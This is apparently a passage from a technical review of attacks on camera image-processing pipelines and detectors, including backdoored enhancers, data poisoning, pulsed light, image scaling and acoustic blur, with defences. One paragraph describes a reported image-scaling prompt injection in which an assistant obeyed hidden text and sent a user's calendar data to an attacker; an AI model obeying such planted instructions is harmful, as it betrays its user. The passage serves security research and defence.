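YOLO11X failed to recognise many of the altered signs, but Zhu and colleagues report that the patch evaded detection less effectively than the cloak. Their physical tests treated each sign as a single picture, apart from some successful trials with an aluminium sign. A car approaching a sign records it many times at different sizes. Several commercial cars have a sign memory that would retain even one successful detection, so removing the sign from 17 of 20 frames would not be enough to deceive them.

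### Altering objects instead of removing them

An attacker can also leave the object in the picture but change it so that the detector makes a mistake. *I2I Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this a year before the cloak. The title refers to image-to-image networks, which turn one picture into another. The researchers trained a denoiser that worked normally until a faint digital trigger appeared, and then replaced the entire picture with an unrelated image of a bug.

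To attack detectors, Jiang and colleagues used a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors in most pictures it is added to. They trained the denoiser to output a clean picture with this pattern added when the trigger was present. The third view depends on processing to remove adversarial patterns from an image, but this denoiser added one.

Jiang and colleagues computed the pattern for one detector and tested it on three others. In 68.0% to 87.2% of cases, depending on the denoiser and the detector, the attack made the detector report objects that were not there. Such an attack could exhaust a guard with false alarms or make a car brake unnecessarily, but it would not hide an intruder. All four detectors were versions of YOLOv3 with different backbone networks, so the test provides little evidence about detectors of other designs.

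Other processing stages may be vulnerable to similar attacks. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* (2024) describes a backdoor in a neural-network codec, with versions intended to mislead face recognition and segmentation.

### Poisoned pictures that look normal

If the attacker can only supply data, the attack with the bug has a practical weakness, because anyone who looks through the training set will notice a photograph of a street paired with a picture of an insect. In *BadSR*, Guo and colleagues tried to make the poisoned target look normal.

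Their method relies on the difference between pixels and features. A neural network converts a picture into a long list of numbers that describe its textures and shapes. Two pictures can look almost the same to a person while their lists differ greatly. Let y be the clear photograph, t the unrelated picture whose effect the attacker wants, and φ the network that computes the features. The attacker looks for a picture y′ that makes

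‖φ(y′) − φ(t)‖²

as small as possible, while ‖y′ − y‖ stays below a fixed limit. The first condition pulls the features of y′ towards those of the unrelated picture, and the second keeps y′ looking like the original. Sun and colleagues used a similar calculation for the opposite purpose, to produce training targets that help a detector.

Guo and colleagues report that their poisoned targets are much closer to the original photographs than those of the earlier attack. Their targets had a PSNR of 28.97 dB, a typical difference of about 9 brightness levels, compared with 5.25 dB, or about 139 levels, for the earlier ones. They describe the pictures as almost identical to the originals, but with an SSIM of 0.69, someone comparing them side by side would probably see differences in texture.

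Guo and colleagues poisoned the clear images that super-resolution networks are trained to reproduce. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a classifier trained to recognise the features of an unrelated picture found them in 80.9% to 90.1% of triggered outputs. On ordinary images, output quality fell by less than 0.2 dB. Poisoning the pictures that would influence training most is especially useful to an attacker who can alter only a few. With one network, this selection raised the success rate from 50.4% to 68.4% when 5% of the data was poisoned, but only from 88.5% to 91.0% at 20%.

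They then passed the enlarged pictures to three untampered detectors, again versions of YOLOv3. The ranges cover five super-resolution networks.

| Backbone of the detector | mAP, untampered enhancer | mAP, compromised enhancer, no trigger | Attack success with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetv2 | 71.1 to 74.5 | 69.3 to 72.7 | 62.4% to 65.9% |
| Darknet53 | 75.7 to 78.2 | 74.1 to 76.6 | 66.8% to 70.2% |
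| EfficientNet | 73.4 to 76.0 | 71.8 to 74.3 | 64.2% to 68.2% |

Darknet53 was the most accurate detector on ordinary images, but the attack affected it most. Its accuracy on those images did not protect it, as the first view predicts.

But the success rates are hard to interpret, because detectors with these mAP scores also make mistakes without an attack. Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector misidentifies an object or fails to detect it correctly. If a detector made at least one such mistake in 40% of ordinary pictures, a success rate of 65% would mean the attack had added only 25 percentage points.

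The comparison also lacks a test in which the triggered picture goes through an untampered enhancer. The trigger is an adversarial perturbation that Guo and colleagues computed to spoil the output of a super-resolution network, so some of the detectors' errors may come from the trigger alone. Jiang and colleagues omitted the same test, and their trigger is also a perturbation computed against an enhancer. Neither set of detector results shows how much damage the backdoor adds. The cloak experiments don't have this problem, because the detector easily found the cloaked person when the enhancer was not compromised.

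### An enhancer that needs no trigger

A newer attack uses no trigger. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid (2026) trained enhancers to alter every picture of a chosen class, military aircraft, aiming to make a classifier label them as tractor trailers. The attacker needs no access to the scene or to the camera's input after delivering the model.

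The training loss combines the usual reconstruction error with the classifier's error, computed with false labels for aircraft and correct labels for everything else. With a five-class classifier, the attack succeeded on 68% to 82% of aircraft pictures, depending on the enhancer. For the transformer SwinIR, it succeeded on 80%, and PSNR was slightly higher than for the untampered version.

The attack worked less well with 20 classes. The classifier labelled only 14% to 26% of aircraft as tractor trailers, although it mislabelled 34% to 60% of them overall, compared with 10% to 12% normally. PSNR fell by 2.7 to 6.5 dB, and the pictures had visible artefacts and distorted colours. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the larger classifier may be more robust, or that the two parts of the loss are harder to balance when aircraft make up only 5% of the pictures.

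These results come from a single classifier, which the attacker used during training, and from one pair of classes. They do not show that an enhancer could hide aircraft from a detector. The attack is also easier to discover than a backdoor. In the test with five classes, SwinIR's tampering would have reduced the overall accuracy from 97.6% to 82.4%, because the classifier would have mislabelled four out of five aircraft. A customer who measured only picture quality would miss this, but running the classifier on a few dozen aircraft would reveal it. An enhancer with a backdoor passes both checks unless the customer happens to test it with the cloak that triggers it.

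### Removal compared with alteration

Altering an object is easier than removing it because the enhancer does not have to invent a background, and changing brightness by a few levels may be enough. But the result depends on the detector. When Jiang and colleagues used detectors trained on attacked images, the attack's success rate fell to between 44.6% and 60.2%. That training would not help if the enhancer removed the object thoroughly.

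An alteration also leaves the intruder on the recording, where a guard or later investigator can identify them. A removal can mislead the guard and the investigator too, as three out of four judgements in the user study suggest. Alteration may be enough for an attacker who only has to get past an automatic gate or a car's emergency braking. An attacker who wants to cross a guarded car park without leaving a usable recording needs removal, and must control the enhancer's training or a substantial share of its data.

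## Can an attacker outside the camera corrupt its image processing?

An attacker who cannot influence an enhancer's training may still be able to make the camera's own processing fail. HDR fusion assumes steady light, image stabilisation assumes accurate motion sensors, and some resizing methods assume that neighbouring pixels are alike. If an outsider breaks one of these assumptions, the camera can turn a good view of the scene into a bad picture, even though every component is as the manufacturer delivered it. The detector then fails as the first view predicts.

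### Pulsed light and exposures that disagree

The light pulsing at the car park camera from outside the fence is an example of FLASH, an attack that Domeke and colleagues presented in September 2026. It makes the exposures in temporal HDR fusion inconsistent, rather than blinding the sensor as a laser can.

Suppose the camera takes a short exposure of 1 millisecond and a long one of 10 milliseconds, and a patch of tarmac sends it 5 units of light per millisecond. The readings are 5 and 50, and dividing each by its exposure time gives a brightness of 5 for both. A steady lamp that adds 20 units per millisecond raises the readings to 25 and 250, which both give a brightness of 25. But if a pulse of light instead adds 200 units during the long exposure and none during the short one, the readings are 5 and 250. The fusion stage then has to combine brightnesses of 5 and 25 for the same patch.

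The result is hard to predict because manufacturers keep their fusion rules secret. A camera that averages the two values will make the picture too bright. A camera that rejects the long exposure as overexposed must rely on the short one, which recorded almost nothing in the shadows. This could explain why some pictures in the experiments came out dark, but Domeke and colleagues could not observe the fusion inside commercial cameras.

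The attacker does not need to know the fusion rules or synchronise the lamp exactly with the camera. Flicker from ordinary LED lamps already disturbs HDR cameras by accident.

Domeke and colleagues tested eight devices, seven of them indoors in low light. They compared FLASH with a steady light of the same measured strength and with a light flashing at random frequencies. In the table, "extreme" is the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under FLASH than under the comparison light.

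| Camera | Median brightness change, against steady light | Extreme | Median brightness change, against random flashing | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | +213.9% | 50.0% | +10.4% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | −42.6% | 33.7% | −46.8% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | +317.6% | 0.0% | +162.3% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | +350.9% | 0.0% | +4.3% | 0.0% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | +159.1% | 0.0% | −6.8% | 0.0% |
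| onn Indoor Camera | −4.6% | 0.0% | −5.2% | 0.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no HDR) | −41.5% | 1.0% | +269.4% | 6.3% |

The same lamp darkened the images from some cameras and brightened those from others. It did both on the iPhone, where half the frames were extremely dark but the median frame was about three times as bright as under steady light. The overall brightness of the onn camera's images hardly changed, but the contrast between the test target and its background fell by 48.8%.

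The figures for extreme darkening are easy to misread because they compare the picture under attack with a lit scene. In an example from the Wyze camera, the median brightness was 68.2 under steady light, 9.0 under FLASH, and 11.2 with no lamp. The ordinary night picture was therefore also more than 80% darker than the one under steady light, and FLASH made the scene only about 20% darker than it had been before the attack. Remarkably, FLASH did not brighten the picture even though it shone a bright lamp at the camera, whereas both of the other lights did.

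The Wyze camera also responded as if the scene were too dark, switching on its automatic spotlight or infrared mode in all 10 trials with FLASH, but in none of the 10 with steady light and none of the 10 with random flashing. If the type of light made no difference, each of these 10-to-0 splits would have a probability of about 1 in 185,000. This is good evidence that the timing of the pulses matters, but weaker evidence of harm, since a spotlight that comes on in a dark car park may help a guard notice the intruder.

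The experiments do not fully isolate HDR fusion as the cause. The Raspberry Pi HQ Camera did not use HDR, yet 27.0% of its frames were at least 50% darker than under steady light, and 30.3% were at least 50% darker than under random flashing. Domeke and colleagues conclude that strong light can also disturb other stages, but note that the most extreme darkening occurred on cameras with HDR or related processing.

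### Where the pulsed light stops working

FLASH needs a clear line of sight to the camera and a dark scene. In simulations, the effect dropped sharply when the attacker's lamp was more than about 10 metres away, and it weakened as the lamp pointed away from the camera. In simulated daylight, brightness changed by less than about 8% even at the closest settings. In measurements on the iPhone, FLASH raised the median brightness by about 60 levels in complete darkness but lowered it by only 6 in dim light. The lamp that makes the car park hard to photograph may therefore also weaken the attack.

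The attack should not work the same way on sensors that capture bright and dark areas simultaneously, because they do not take successive exposures. A camera that an attacker picks at random may have such a sensor, or it may respond like the Kodak and only produce a brighter picture.

The eighth device was a comma 3X, a driver-assistance unit that runs software called OpenPilot. Domeke and colleagues tested it outdoors in a parked car, with the lamp a few metres in front of the camera. The screen displayed a green path when the road was clear and a red, blocked path when an object was in front of the car, but under FLASH it displayed neither.

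They also exported the video and compared it with recordings made without the pulses. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23 of 100 frames, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. In the median frame, however, the cone was much brighter than without the pulses. The areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian never became severely dark. The pedestrian's contrast with the background increased, although glare and a dark horizontal band hid parts of the road.

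The pedestrian test most closely resembles the case of the person in the car park, and it offers little evidence that an attack would work. But a brighter patch is not necessarily easier to recognise, and Domeke and colleagues did not run a detector on the video. They do not claim that object detection failed, or that any particular component caused the path to disappear from the screen. The car was stationary, so the trial does not show how it would have steered or braked.

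The dark band in the comma 3X video could also come from a rolling shutter rather than from HDR fusion. Many sensors use this kind of shutter, which reads the image row by row, so a flickering light can brighten some rows and not others. In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2021) used this effect to create stripes that people at the scene could not see, and made image classifiers give a wrong label of the attacker's choice in up to 84% of attempts.

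Automatic exposure can also help an attacker. *GhostImage* (2020) describes how a projector can place a false object in a lens flare while the camera's exposure control darkens the rest of the scene, making the false object stand out. In one example, the detector YOLOv3 reported a stop sign that existed only in the flare. This attack gives more control over the result than FLASH, but it assumes that the attacker knows the recognition model.

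### Resizing that reveals a different picture

An image-scaling attack exploits the last step before the detector, when software shrinks the picture to the detector's input size. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) made a photograph that looked like a sheep at full size and like a wolf after resizing. Baidu's image-recognition service labelled it "Grey Wolf" with a confidence of 0.94. The attack also worked on services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun and Tencent, although Xiao and colleagues could not see how these services processed images.

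Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the cause to pixels that the resizing step ignores. In their example, a common method called bilinear scaling reduces a row of nine pixels to two. The first output pixel is the average of the third and fourth input pixels, the second is a copy of the seventh, and the other six input pixels have no effect.

Suppose all nine pixels show tarmac with a brightness of 60. The two output pixels are then also 60. If an attacker changes pixels 3, 4 and 7 to 200, the row becomes

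60, 60, **200**, **200**, 60, 60, **200**, 60, 60

and both output pixels become 200. The attacker has altered a third of the original row but controls the whole of the small one. Since images have two dimensions, the same reduction in height would leave only a ninth of the pixels with any influence. The greater the reduction, the fewer pixels the attacker has to change.

To hide a person, the attacker works in the opposite direction and gives the pixels that count the colour of tarmac. Let S be the original photograph, T the small picture the attacker wants the detector to receive, and Δ the change. The attacker looks for

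the smallest Δ for which scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

while keeping every pixel within the normal range of brightness. A person looking at S + Δ still sees the original scene, perhaps with some faint speckling, while the detector receives T. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) also considers attacks that change only part of the picture, which is what an attacker would need to remove one person from a busy scene.

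The calculation does not involve the detector, so the attack does not depend on the detector's training or design. As with a removal attack, a detector trained on clean data is no safer than any other. The attacker must know the resizing method and the final size, but software libraries offer only a few methods, and Xiao and colleagues found the right settings by sending test images to the services.

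Resizing is common even when a system always uses the same camera. Xiao and colleagues point to sample driving models from the chip company NVIDIA, which took images of 200 by 66 pixels. None of the cameras NVIDIA recommended for these models produced images of that size, so developers who used the models unchanged had to resize every frame.

Not every shrinking method is vulnerable. If the software averages each block of nine pixels, and all nine have a value of 60, changing one to 200 raises the output only to about 76. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that some widely used software was safe by default, and that smoothing the picture before shrinking it removed the threat in its tests.

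Konrad Rieck, who worked with Quiring and colleagues, said when the research was announced that nobody had yet reported a real attack (TU Braunschweig, 2020). *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by Trail of Bits, describes successful image-scaling attacks on Google's Gemini command-line tool, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant and Genspark. Trail of Bits hid written instructions in pictures so that the text became readable only after resizing. In one demonstration, the assistant followed the hidden instructions and sent a user's calendar data to the attacker. Vertex AI Studio displayed the harmless full-size picture while the model received the resized one.

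Security researchers carried out these demonstrations on language-model assistants. The results show that developers of current products still overlook the resizing step, but they do not show that surveillance or vehicle detectors have the same flaw.

The strongest reason to doubt this threat is that the attacker has to set the values of particular pixels in a digital image, which a person standing in the car park cannot do. A printed pattern would have to line up with the camera's pixel grid, and the lens, demosaicing and compression would blur it. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) extends the idea to a camera's own imaging pipeline, but its attacker also manipulates image data rather than the scene. The attack is therefore possible outside the camera only where someone can alter the video before it reaches the detector, or where a service accepts pictures from strangers.

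An intruder who can alter live video has simpler options, such as replacing the whole stream with old footage of an empty car park. That would deceive the guard as well as the detector, whereas the scaling attack leaves the intruder visible on the full-size recording. The scaling attack makes more sense against a system that searches uploaded photographs or videos, because the uploader controls every pixel.

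The technique could also hide data poisoning. Quiring and colleagues point out that a backdoor trigger can be invisible in a full-size training picture and appear when the training software shrinks it. A developer who inspected the original files would find nothing wrong, but the detector would still be trained on poisoned images.

### Sound that blurs the picture

Many cameras have an image stabiliser, which corrects for shaking while the shutter is open. It relies on tiny motion sensors containing a mass that shifts when the camera moves. The stabiliser then moves the lens or image sensor to compensate, although some stabilisers make the correction in software instead.

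Sound can also make the sensor's mass vibrate if its pitch is close to the mass's natural frequency. The sensor then registers motion although the camera is still, and the stabiliser corrects for this false motion, blurring a picture that would have been sharp. In *Poltergeist*, Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021) used this effect to attack object detectors.

The distance over which a point is smeared, when the false motion is sideways, is

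smear = f · a · T² / (2u)

where f is the camera's focal length, a the false acceleration, T the exposure time and u the distance to the object. Doubling the exposure time quadruples the smear, so a camera that uses long exposures at night should be easier to disturb.

Each pixel of the blurred picture is the average of the pixels along the path of the smear. Suppose the person in the car park is 10 pixels wide and 40 levels brighter than the tarmac. If the smear is 50 pixels long, at most 10 of the 50 pixels in each average belong to the person, so the difference falls from 40 levels to at most 8. The blur also removes the person's outline, which the detector would otherwise use.

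Blur can also make a detector detect an object that does not exist. A smeared patch of colour may have the shape of a car or a pedestrian, and a smeared car may resemble a bus. Ji and colleagues used a computer search to find blurs with the desired effect. The search relied only on the detector's output (its labels, boxes and confidence scores), but they assumed that the attacker could study a camera of the same model.

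They first simulated the attack on 400 photographs from two driving datasets, using five detectors, including one from Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. They then tested it with a Samsung S20 phone mounted in a moving car. For each of three goals, they recorded a five-second video in each of four places. They ran the detector Faster R-CNN on the resulting 1,800 frames.

| Goal | Simulation | Phone in a moving car | Range over the four places |
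|---|---|---|---|
| Hide an object | 100% | 98.3% | 95.2% to 100% |
| Create an object | 87.9% | 43.7% | 17.1% to 75.7% |
| Change an object's label | 95.1% | 43.1% | 15.0% to 81.4% |

The simulation and the car tests counted success differently, so the lower figures for creating and changing objects in the car do not mean that the attack lost half its strength outside the simulation. In the simulation, creating any object relevant to driving counted as a success, while each test in the car had a specific goal, such as creating a truck or turning a car into a bus. When Ji and colleagues required a specific object in the simulation, the attack created it only 16.6% to 46.2% of the time on average, depending on the detector and dataset. The results in the car are as good as that, although they cover just four scenes.

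In the simulation, the attack created a false person in 12.0% to 88.7% of pictures, but a false stop sign in no more than 16.5%. A stop sign has a particular shape and colour, which an attacker can rarely produce by smearing what is already in view.

Hiding an object is easier because the attacker does not need a particular blur. In an example from Ji and colleagues, the detector still found a car after slight blurring but missed it after medium and heavy blurring. Since enough blur will defeat almost any detector, a 100% success rate is little evidence of precision. In the test that hid a person in the moving car, the success rate was 98.1%, so the detector still found the person in about three of the 150 frames, which would have triggered an alarm that needs only one detection.

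The phone was also an easy target because the speaker was inside the car, about 10 centimetres away, and the attacker photographed the scene and computed the blur before playing the sound. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues found that a speaker 1.1 metres away could still make the phone's motion sensor give a chosen false reading, although the power needed rose with distance. They also suggested that an attacker might attach a speaker to the vehicle or take over one already on board. They did not attack a vehicle's own camera, and they said it was unclear which products are at risk. The attack also requires a vulnerable stabiliser, which a camera bolted to a wall in the car park may not have.

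In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) tested lower, audible sounds on a webcam without a stabiliser. They filmed 100 photographs on a monitor while the sound played, then ran YOLO11 on the videos. In two narrow ranges of pitch, the detection rate fell by nearly 10%. They suspect that the sound shook the webcam's lightweight autofocus lens.

This effect is much weaker than the one in *Poltergeist*, and the measure is different. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues define the detection rate as the share of the detector's reports with a confidence of at least 0.5, so an object that the detector misses is not counted. They argue that an attack could work from further away with low-frequency sounds, which travel better through air and around obstacles. But they had fixed the webcam directly to the speaker, so much of the vibration may have passed through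 the mounting. The experiment does not show that the sound would have the same effect across a car park.

Researchers have also combined sound with other attacks. *TPatch* (2024) describes a printed patch that deceives a detector only when sound blurs the picture in a particular way. The patch could stay in place without causing errors until the attacker triggers it, although *TPatch* acknowledges that the required blur may be hard to produce in practice. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) uses acoustic blur against software that follows objects from frame to frame, but it simulates the blur digitally, so its results do not show that a speaker could produce the same effect.

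### Perturbations aimed at an untampered enhancer

An outsider could also try to exploit a low-light, rain-removal or haze-removal model G without tampering with it or the detector D. The attacker would look for a small change δ that leaves the camera image x looking normal but causes G to produce a picture that misleads D, so that D(G(x + δ)) is wrong.

Brightening could help such an attack. With the gamma compression described earlier (γ = 0.45), raising a pixel from 1% to 1.1% of full brightness raises the output from about 12.6% to 13.1%, a change more than five times as large. At 50% brightness, the same input change would shrink by about a third. A perturbation too faint to notice in a dark image can therefore be much stronger when it reaches the detector. But brightening amplifies ordinary noise just as much, and a denoiser trained to remove that noise may remove the perturbation too.

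There is little evidence from actual detectors. A brief search for work from 2025 and 2026 on low-light models found no study that attacked an untampered enhancer and measured the effect on a detector. The search did not cover rain and haze removal, where such studies may exist.

Two papers from 2026 cover related subjects but do not answer the question. *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) uses "attack" to mean generating difficult noise during training so that the enhancer learns to handle it. Zhang and colleagues tested how much enhancing night photographs helped programs that detect objects and faces or label the parts of a street scene. Researchers could get the missing evidence by repeating that test on perturbed photographs, both with and without enhancement. Without the unenhanced photographs for comparison,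 they could not tell whether the errors came from the enhancer or from the perturbation acting directly on the detector.

Older results make the attack plausible. Phan and colleagues showed that an ISP can amplify a perturbation, though they measured the effect on classifiers rather than detectors. Jiang and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues, used perturbations computed against enhancers as triggers, but the enhancers in their detector tests also contained backdoors. These experiments don't show how often an attack on an untampered enhancer would make a detector miss a person.

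### What an outsider gives up

The table compares these attacks with the compromised enhancer that Zhu and colleagues built.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Control over the result | What an operator sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulsed light | A dark scene, a nearby lamp with a clear view of the camera, and sequential HDR | Low, and different for each camera | Flicker, glare or a dark picture |
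| Image scaling | The ability to edit the image before resizing, and knowledge of the resizing method | High for each edited image | A normal full-size picture with the person in it |
| Sound | A vulnerable stabiliser, a similar camera to study and a speaker close by | High for hiding, moderate for creating or changing objects | A blurred picture |
| Perturbation of an untampered enhancer | The ability to edit the image, or a pattern that survives the camera | Not measured on detectors | Probably a normal picture with the person in it |
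| Compromised enhancer | Control of the training, or of enough training data | High for the chosen object | A normal picture without the person |

Attacks that need only physical access give the attacker the least control. A lamp or a speaker affects much of the frame, and the damage stops when the attacker switches it off. Neither can remove one person from the image without changing the rest of it. An attacker needs access to digital images or to the enhancer's training to do that.

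The difference also affects what a defender can notice. Pulsed light that makes every frame completely black hides the person from any detector, just as a perfect removal does. But the operator can see that a black frame is abnormal, and so know that something is wrong without knowing whether anyone is there. After a successful removal, the picture looks like any other view of an empty car park.

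An obvious failure is enough for some attackers. Someone who needs 10 seconds to cross the car park may not care that the recording is dark, as long as the guard blames the camera and stays inside. A blurred picture can be more serious in a moving car, where the software may have to react before anyone can work out why the image is poor. But the attacker also has to keep a lamp or speaker close to the moving car, which none of these experiments attempted from outside the vehicle.

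## Can upstream manipulation be detected or undone?

A defender's options against upstream manipulation depend on which parts of the pipeline they can inspect. A camera manufacturer can examine the enhancement model and its training data, while the owner of the car park usually receives only finished pictures. Zhu and colleagues tested defences for both, and the manufacturer's were more likely to work.

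### Searching the enhancer for a trigger

A developer who suspects a removal backdoor does not know what the trigger looks like, but a computer can search for it. Zhu and colleagues keep the enhancer f fixed and adjust a square patch p to minimise the average of

|f(x · (1 − m) + p · m) − y| · m

over many pictures. Here x is a degraded picture, y is its clear version, and m is 1 where the patch covers the picture and 0 elsewhere. The patch goes in at random positions. The loss is low only if the enhancer replaces the patch with something close to the background behind it.

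Suppose the patch covers tarmac with a brightness of 60 in one photograph and a wall with a brightness of 140 in another. An untampered denoiser outputs roughly the patch it receives, so no single patch can match both backgrounds. A patch of any brightness between 60 and 140 gives an average error of 40. If the patch is a trigger, a compromised enhancer might output 70 and 130, for an average error of 10.

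Zhu and colleagues searched untampered and compromised versions of U-Net and Restormer, starting from a random patch of 100 by 100 pixels and using about 100 pictures. The compromised versions covered the cloak and the stop-sign patch, each with and without generative training. The search generally ended with much lower losses on the compromised models, and for the cloak, the recovered pattern resembled the fabric.

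The stop-sign patch was harder to find in Restormer. The search never recovered the trigger with generative training, and without that training it succeeded only after an abrupt change, so a developer who stopped the search too early would have judged the model clean. The formula scores only the area under the patch, while this backdoor removes the whole sign around it. This may partly explain the difficulty, but not fully, because the search worked on U-Net.

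The test also needs a threshold for a suspiciously low loss, and two untampered models are too few to estimate its false positive rate. It is designed to detect removal, so it could miss a backdoor that adds a faint adversarial pattern, like the one Jiang and colleagues built.

The search also requires the model's weights, which a camera owner rarely has. Phan and colleagues trained a network to imitate a chip whose internals they could not access, but that would probably not work here. An imitation trained on ordinary pictures would not learn how the enhancer responds to a trigger that none of them contained.

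### Removing the backdoor

A developer who finds a backdoor can reject the model or try to repair it. Fine-tuning trains the model further on trustworthy pictures, which may gradually overwrite the hidden response. Pruning switches off parts of the network that ordinary pictures hardly use, on the theory that the backdoor relies on some of them.

Zhu and colleagues assumed that the developer had about 1,000 clean pictures. Fine-tuning on these pictures for 40 passes steadily weakened the attack in U-Net but hardly affected it in Restormer. They then pruned 10% to 90% of the last convolutional layer in U-Net and of a section of the final decoder block in Restormer. Pruning 90% and fine-tuning for 40 passes removed the cloak backdoor from U-Net and slightly reduced picture quality, but did not remove the backdoor from Restormer.

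The 90% figure refers to one part of the network, so heavier pruning elsewhere might still work on Restormer. But Restormer's resistance to these repairs gives a dishonest supplier another reason to choose it.

### Cleaning the training data

A developer who trains the enhancer on other people's pictures can try to destroy the trigger before training. Guo and colleagues note that defences for super-resolution have received little study. They adapted two from image classification and tested them against their own attack by applying both to the small input pictures in the poisoned training set.

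Bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels. If only every sixteenth level remains and the software rounds down, a trigger that raises a pixel from 100 to 103 disappears, because both values become 96. But rounding can also strengthen a trigger, since a rise from 111 to 113 becomes a rise from 96 to 112. This may be one reason the attack still succeeded at least 70% of the time on each of the five networks with the defence, compared with 80.9% to 90.1% without it.

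JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate gradually as picture quality fell, with a sharp drop only for the ESRGAN network. Stronger compression would remove more of the trigger, but super-resolution developers avoid it because the network has to learn fine detail from the training pictures.

Both treatments change the inputs and leave the poisoned target pictures unchanged. For removal attacks, comparing the two pictures in each pair might work better. A detector should normally find at least as much in the clear picture as in the degraded one, so a person detected only in the degraded picture is a warning sign of tampering. Zhu and colleagues did not test this check. It would not catch the pairs that Guo and colleagues poisoned, because both pictures still show the same objects, and it cannot help a customer who never receives the training data.

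### Mixing the input back into the output

The attacks on enhancers do not alter the camera's original readings, so a defender who has access to them can use them as evidence. Zhu and colleagues suggest superimposing the input on the enhanced picture:

displayed picture = (1 − s) · f(x) + s · x

where s is the share of the input. Suppose the person has a brightness of 100, the tarmac has a brightness of 60, and s is 0.3. A compromised enhancer outputs 60 in place of the person, and the mixture is 0.7 · 60 + 0.3 · 100 = 72. A faint figure reappears, 12 levels brighter than the tarmac.

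The same mixing also restores 30% of the noise the enhancer was supposed to remove, which may cancel its advantage over an ordinary ISP. Mixing is awkward if the input is raw data and the output is a colour picture, because their formats differ. An attacker who knows about the mixing can also train the enhancer to compensate. In the example, an output of about 43 where the person stands gives 0.7 · 43 + 0.3 · 100 ≈ 60, and the person vanishes again.

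This compensation has limits. If the person wore a white coat with a brightness of 250, the input alone would contribute 75, and no normal output could bring the mixture down to 60. An attacker would also struggle to compensate for a share that the owner chose after buying the camera. Zhu and colleagues discuss the defence but do not measure how well it works.

### An alarm for disagreement

A camera could instead process each raw image twice, once with the enhancer and once with simple conventional steps, and run the detector on both versions. If the detector finds a person in the conventional version but not in the enhanced one, the camera raises an alarm. The opposite result should not trigger the alarm, because the enhancer is meant to help the detector find people it would otherwise miss.

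A hypothetical example shows why such an alarm is hard to tune. The camera checks one frame per second for 10 hours, and nearly all of the 36,000 frames are empty. When an intruder appears, the compromised enhancer erases them completely. In empty frames, the detector never reports anyone in the enhanced picture. The alarm misses a manipulated frame whenever the detector overlooks the person in the plain picture, and gives a false alarm whenever the detector reports a person in an empty plain picture. All the rates in the table are invented.

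| Light and detector setting | Person found in plain picture | False reports in empty plain pictures | Manipulated frames missed | False alarms in 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 95% | 0.1% | 5% | 36 |
| Dark, high confidence threshold | 40% | 0.1% | 60% | 36 |
| Dark, medium threshold | 60% | 1% | 40% | 360 |
| Dark, low threshold | 80% | 5% | 20% | 1,800 |

The alarm is weakest in the dark, the condition that led the owner to buy an enhancer. There, the owner can reduce missed manipulation from 60% to 20% of frames only by accepting 50 times as many false alarms.

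If frames were independent, requiring three disagreements in a row would help a great deal. At the medium threshold, false alarms would drop to about one every four weeks, and an intruder in view for 10 seconds would set off the alarm about 70% of the time. But a bush that looks like a person in one frame will probably look like one a second later, and a person the detector misses in deep shadow may go undetected until they move into better light.

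Untampered enhancers would sometimes trigger the alarm too, because they can make a detector miss objects, as in Pham's TaskGuard tests. The alarm would also fail to catch a false object that a compromised enhancer had inserted, since the object would appear only in the enhanced picture.

Most cameras would need new software for this check. They normally discard the raw readings, so the comparison would have to run inside the camera, or the camera would have to save a copy of the readings.

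### Recovering the picture from before enhancement

Saving full raw images takes a lot of storage. In *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI*, Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues (2026) propose a smaller record for a related problem, in which smartphone enhancers invent details even when no one has tampered with them. Their examples include AI-based zoom that changes letters on a number plate and low-light enhancement that makes a QR code unreadable.

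At the moment of capture, the camera still has the picture from before the AI step. It briefly trains a small network to predict the difference between the two pictures at each pixel, using the pixel's position and features of the enhanced picture. The camera stores this network with the photograph. Anyone who has the file can later calculate

recovered picture = enhanced picture − predicted difference

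The stored data takes up 180 KB. In tests with low-light enhancement, the recovered pictures had a PSNR of 36.3 dB, compared with 23.0 dB for a network that worked from the enhanced picture alone. For pictures of text enlarged four times, the figures were 31.3 and 27.2 dB.

Masud and colleagues did not test backdoors or missing people. Their network is trained to minimise the average error over the whole frame, so it might miss a small, distant person. But it also takes each pixel's position as input, so it could in principle store a large difference in one place.

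Video would be more demanding. About 127 KB of the data stays the same for each type of enhancement, but the other 53 KB is specific to each picture. At 25 frames per second, that comes to about 1.3 MB every second, and the camera would have to retrain the network for each frame. A record every second or two would be more practical. The software that creates the record must be outside the attacker's control, or the record could describe a picture from which the person was already missing.

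### Rejecting an exposure that does not fit

Pulsed light corrupts the image before it reaches the enhancer, so comparing the enhancer's input with its output does not help. The evidence is in the separate exposures, before HDR fusion combines them. Domeke and colleagues built a filter that measures the brightness of each exposure and compares it with a clean reference or recent behaviour. If one exposure is abnormal, the filter excludes it or gives it almost no weight, and the camera builds the frame from the others.

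The filter was tested on simulated night scenes with a short, a medium and a long exposure, where only the long one was corrupted. It found the corrupted exposure in all 756 cases and never rejected a clean one. The median deviation in the final picture's brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

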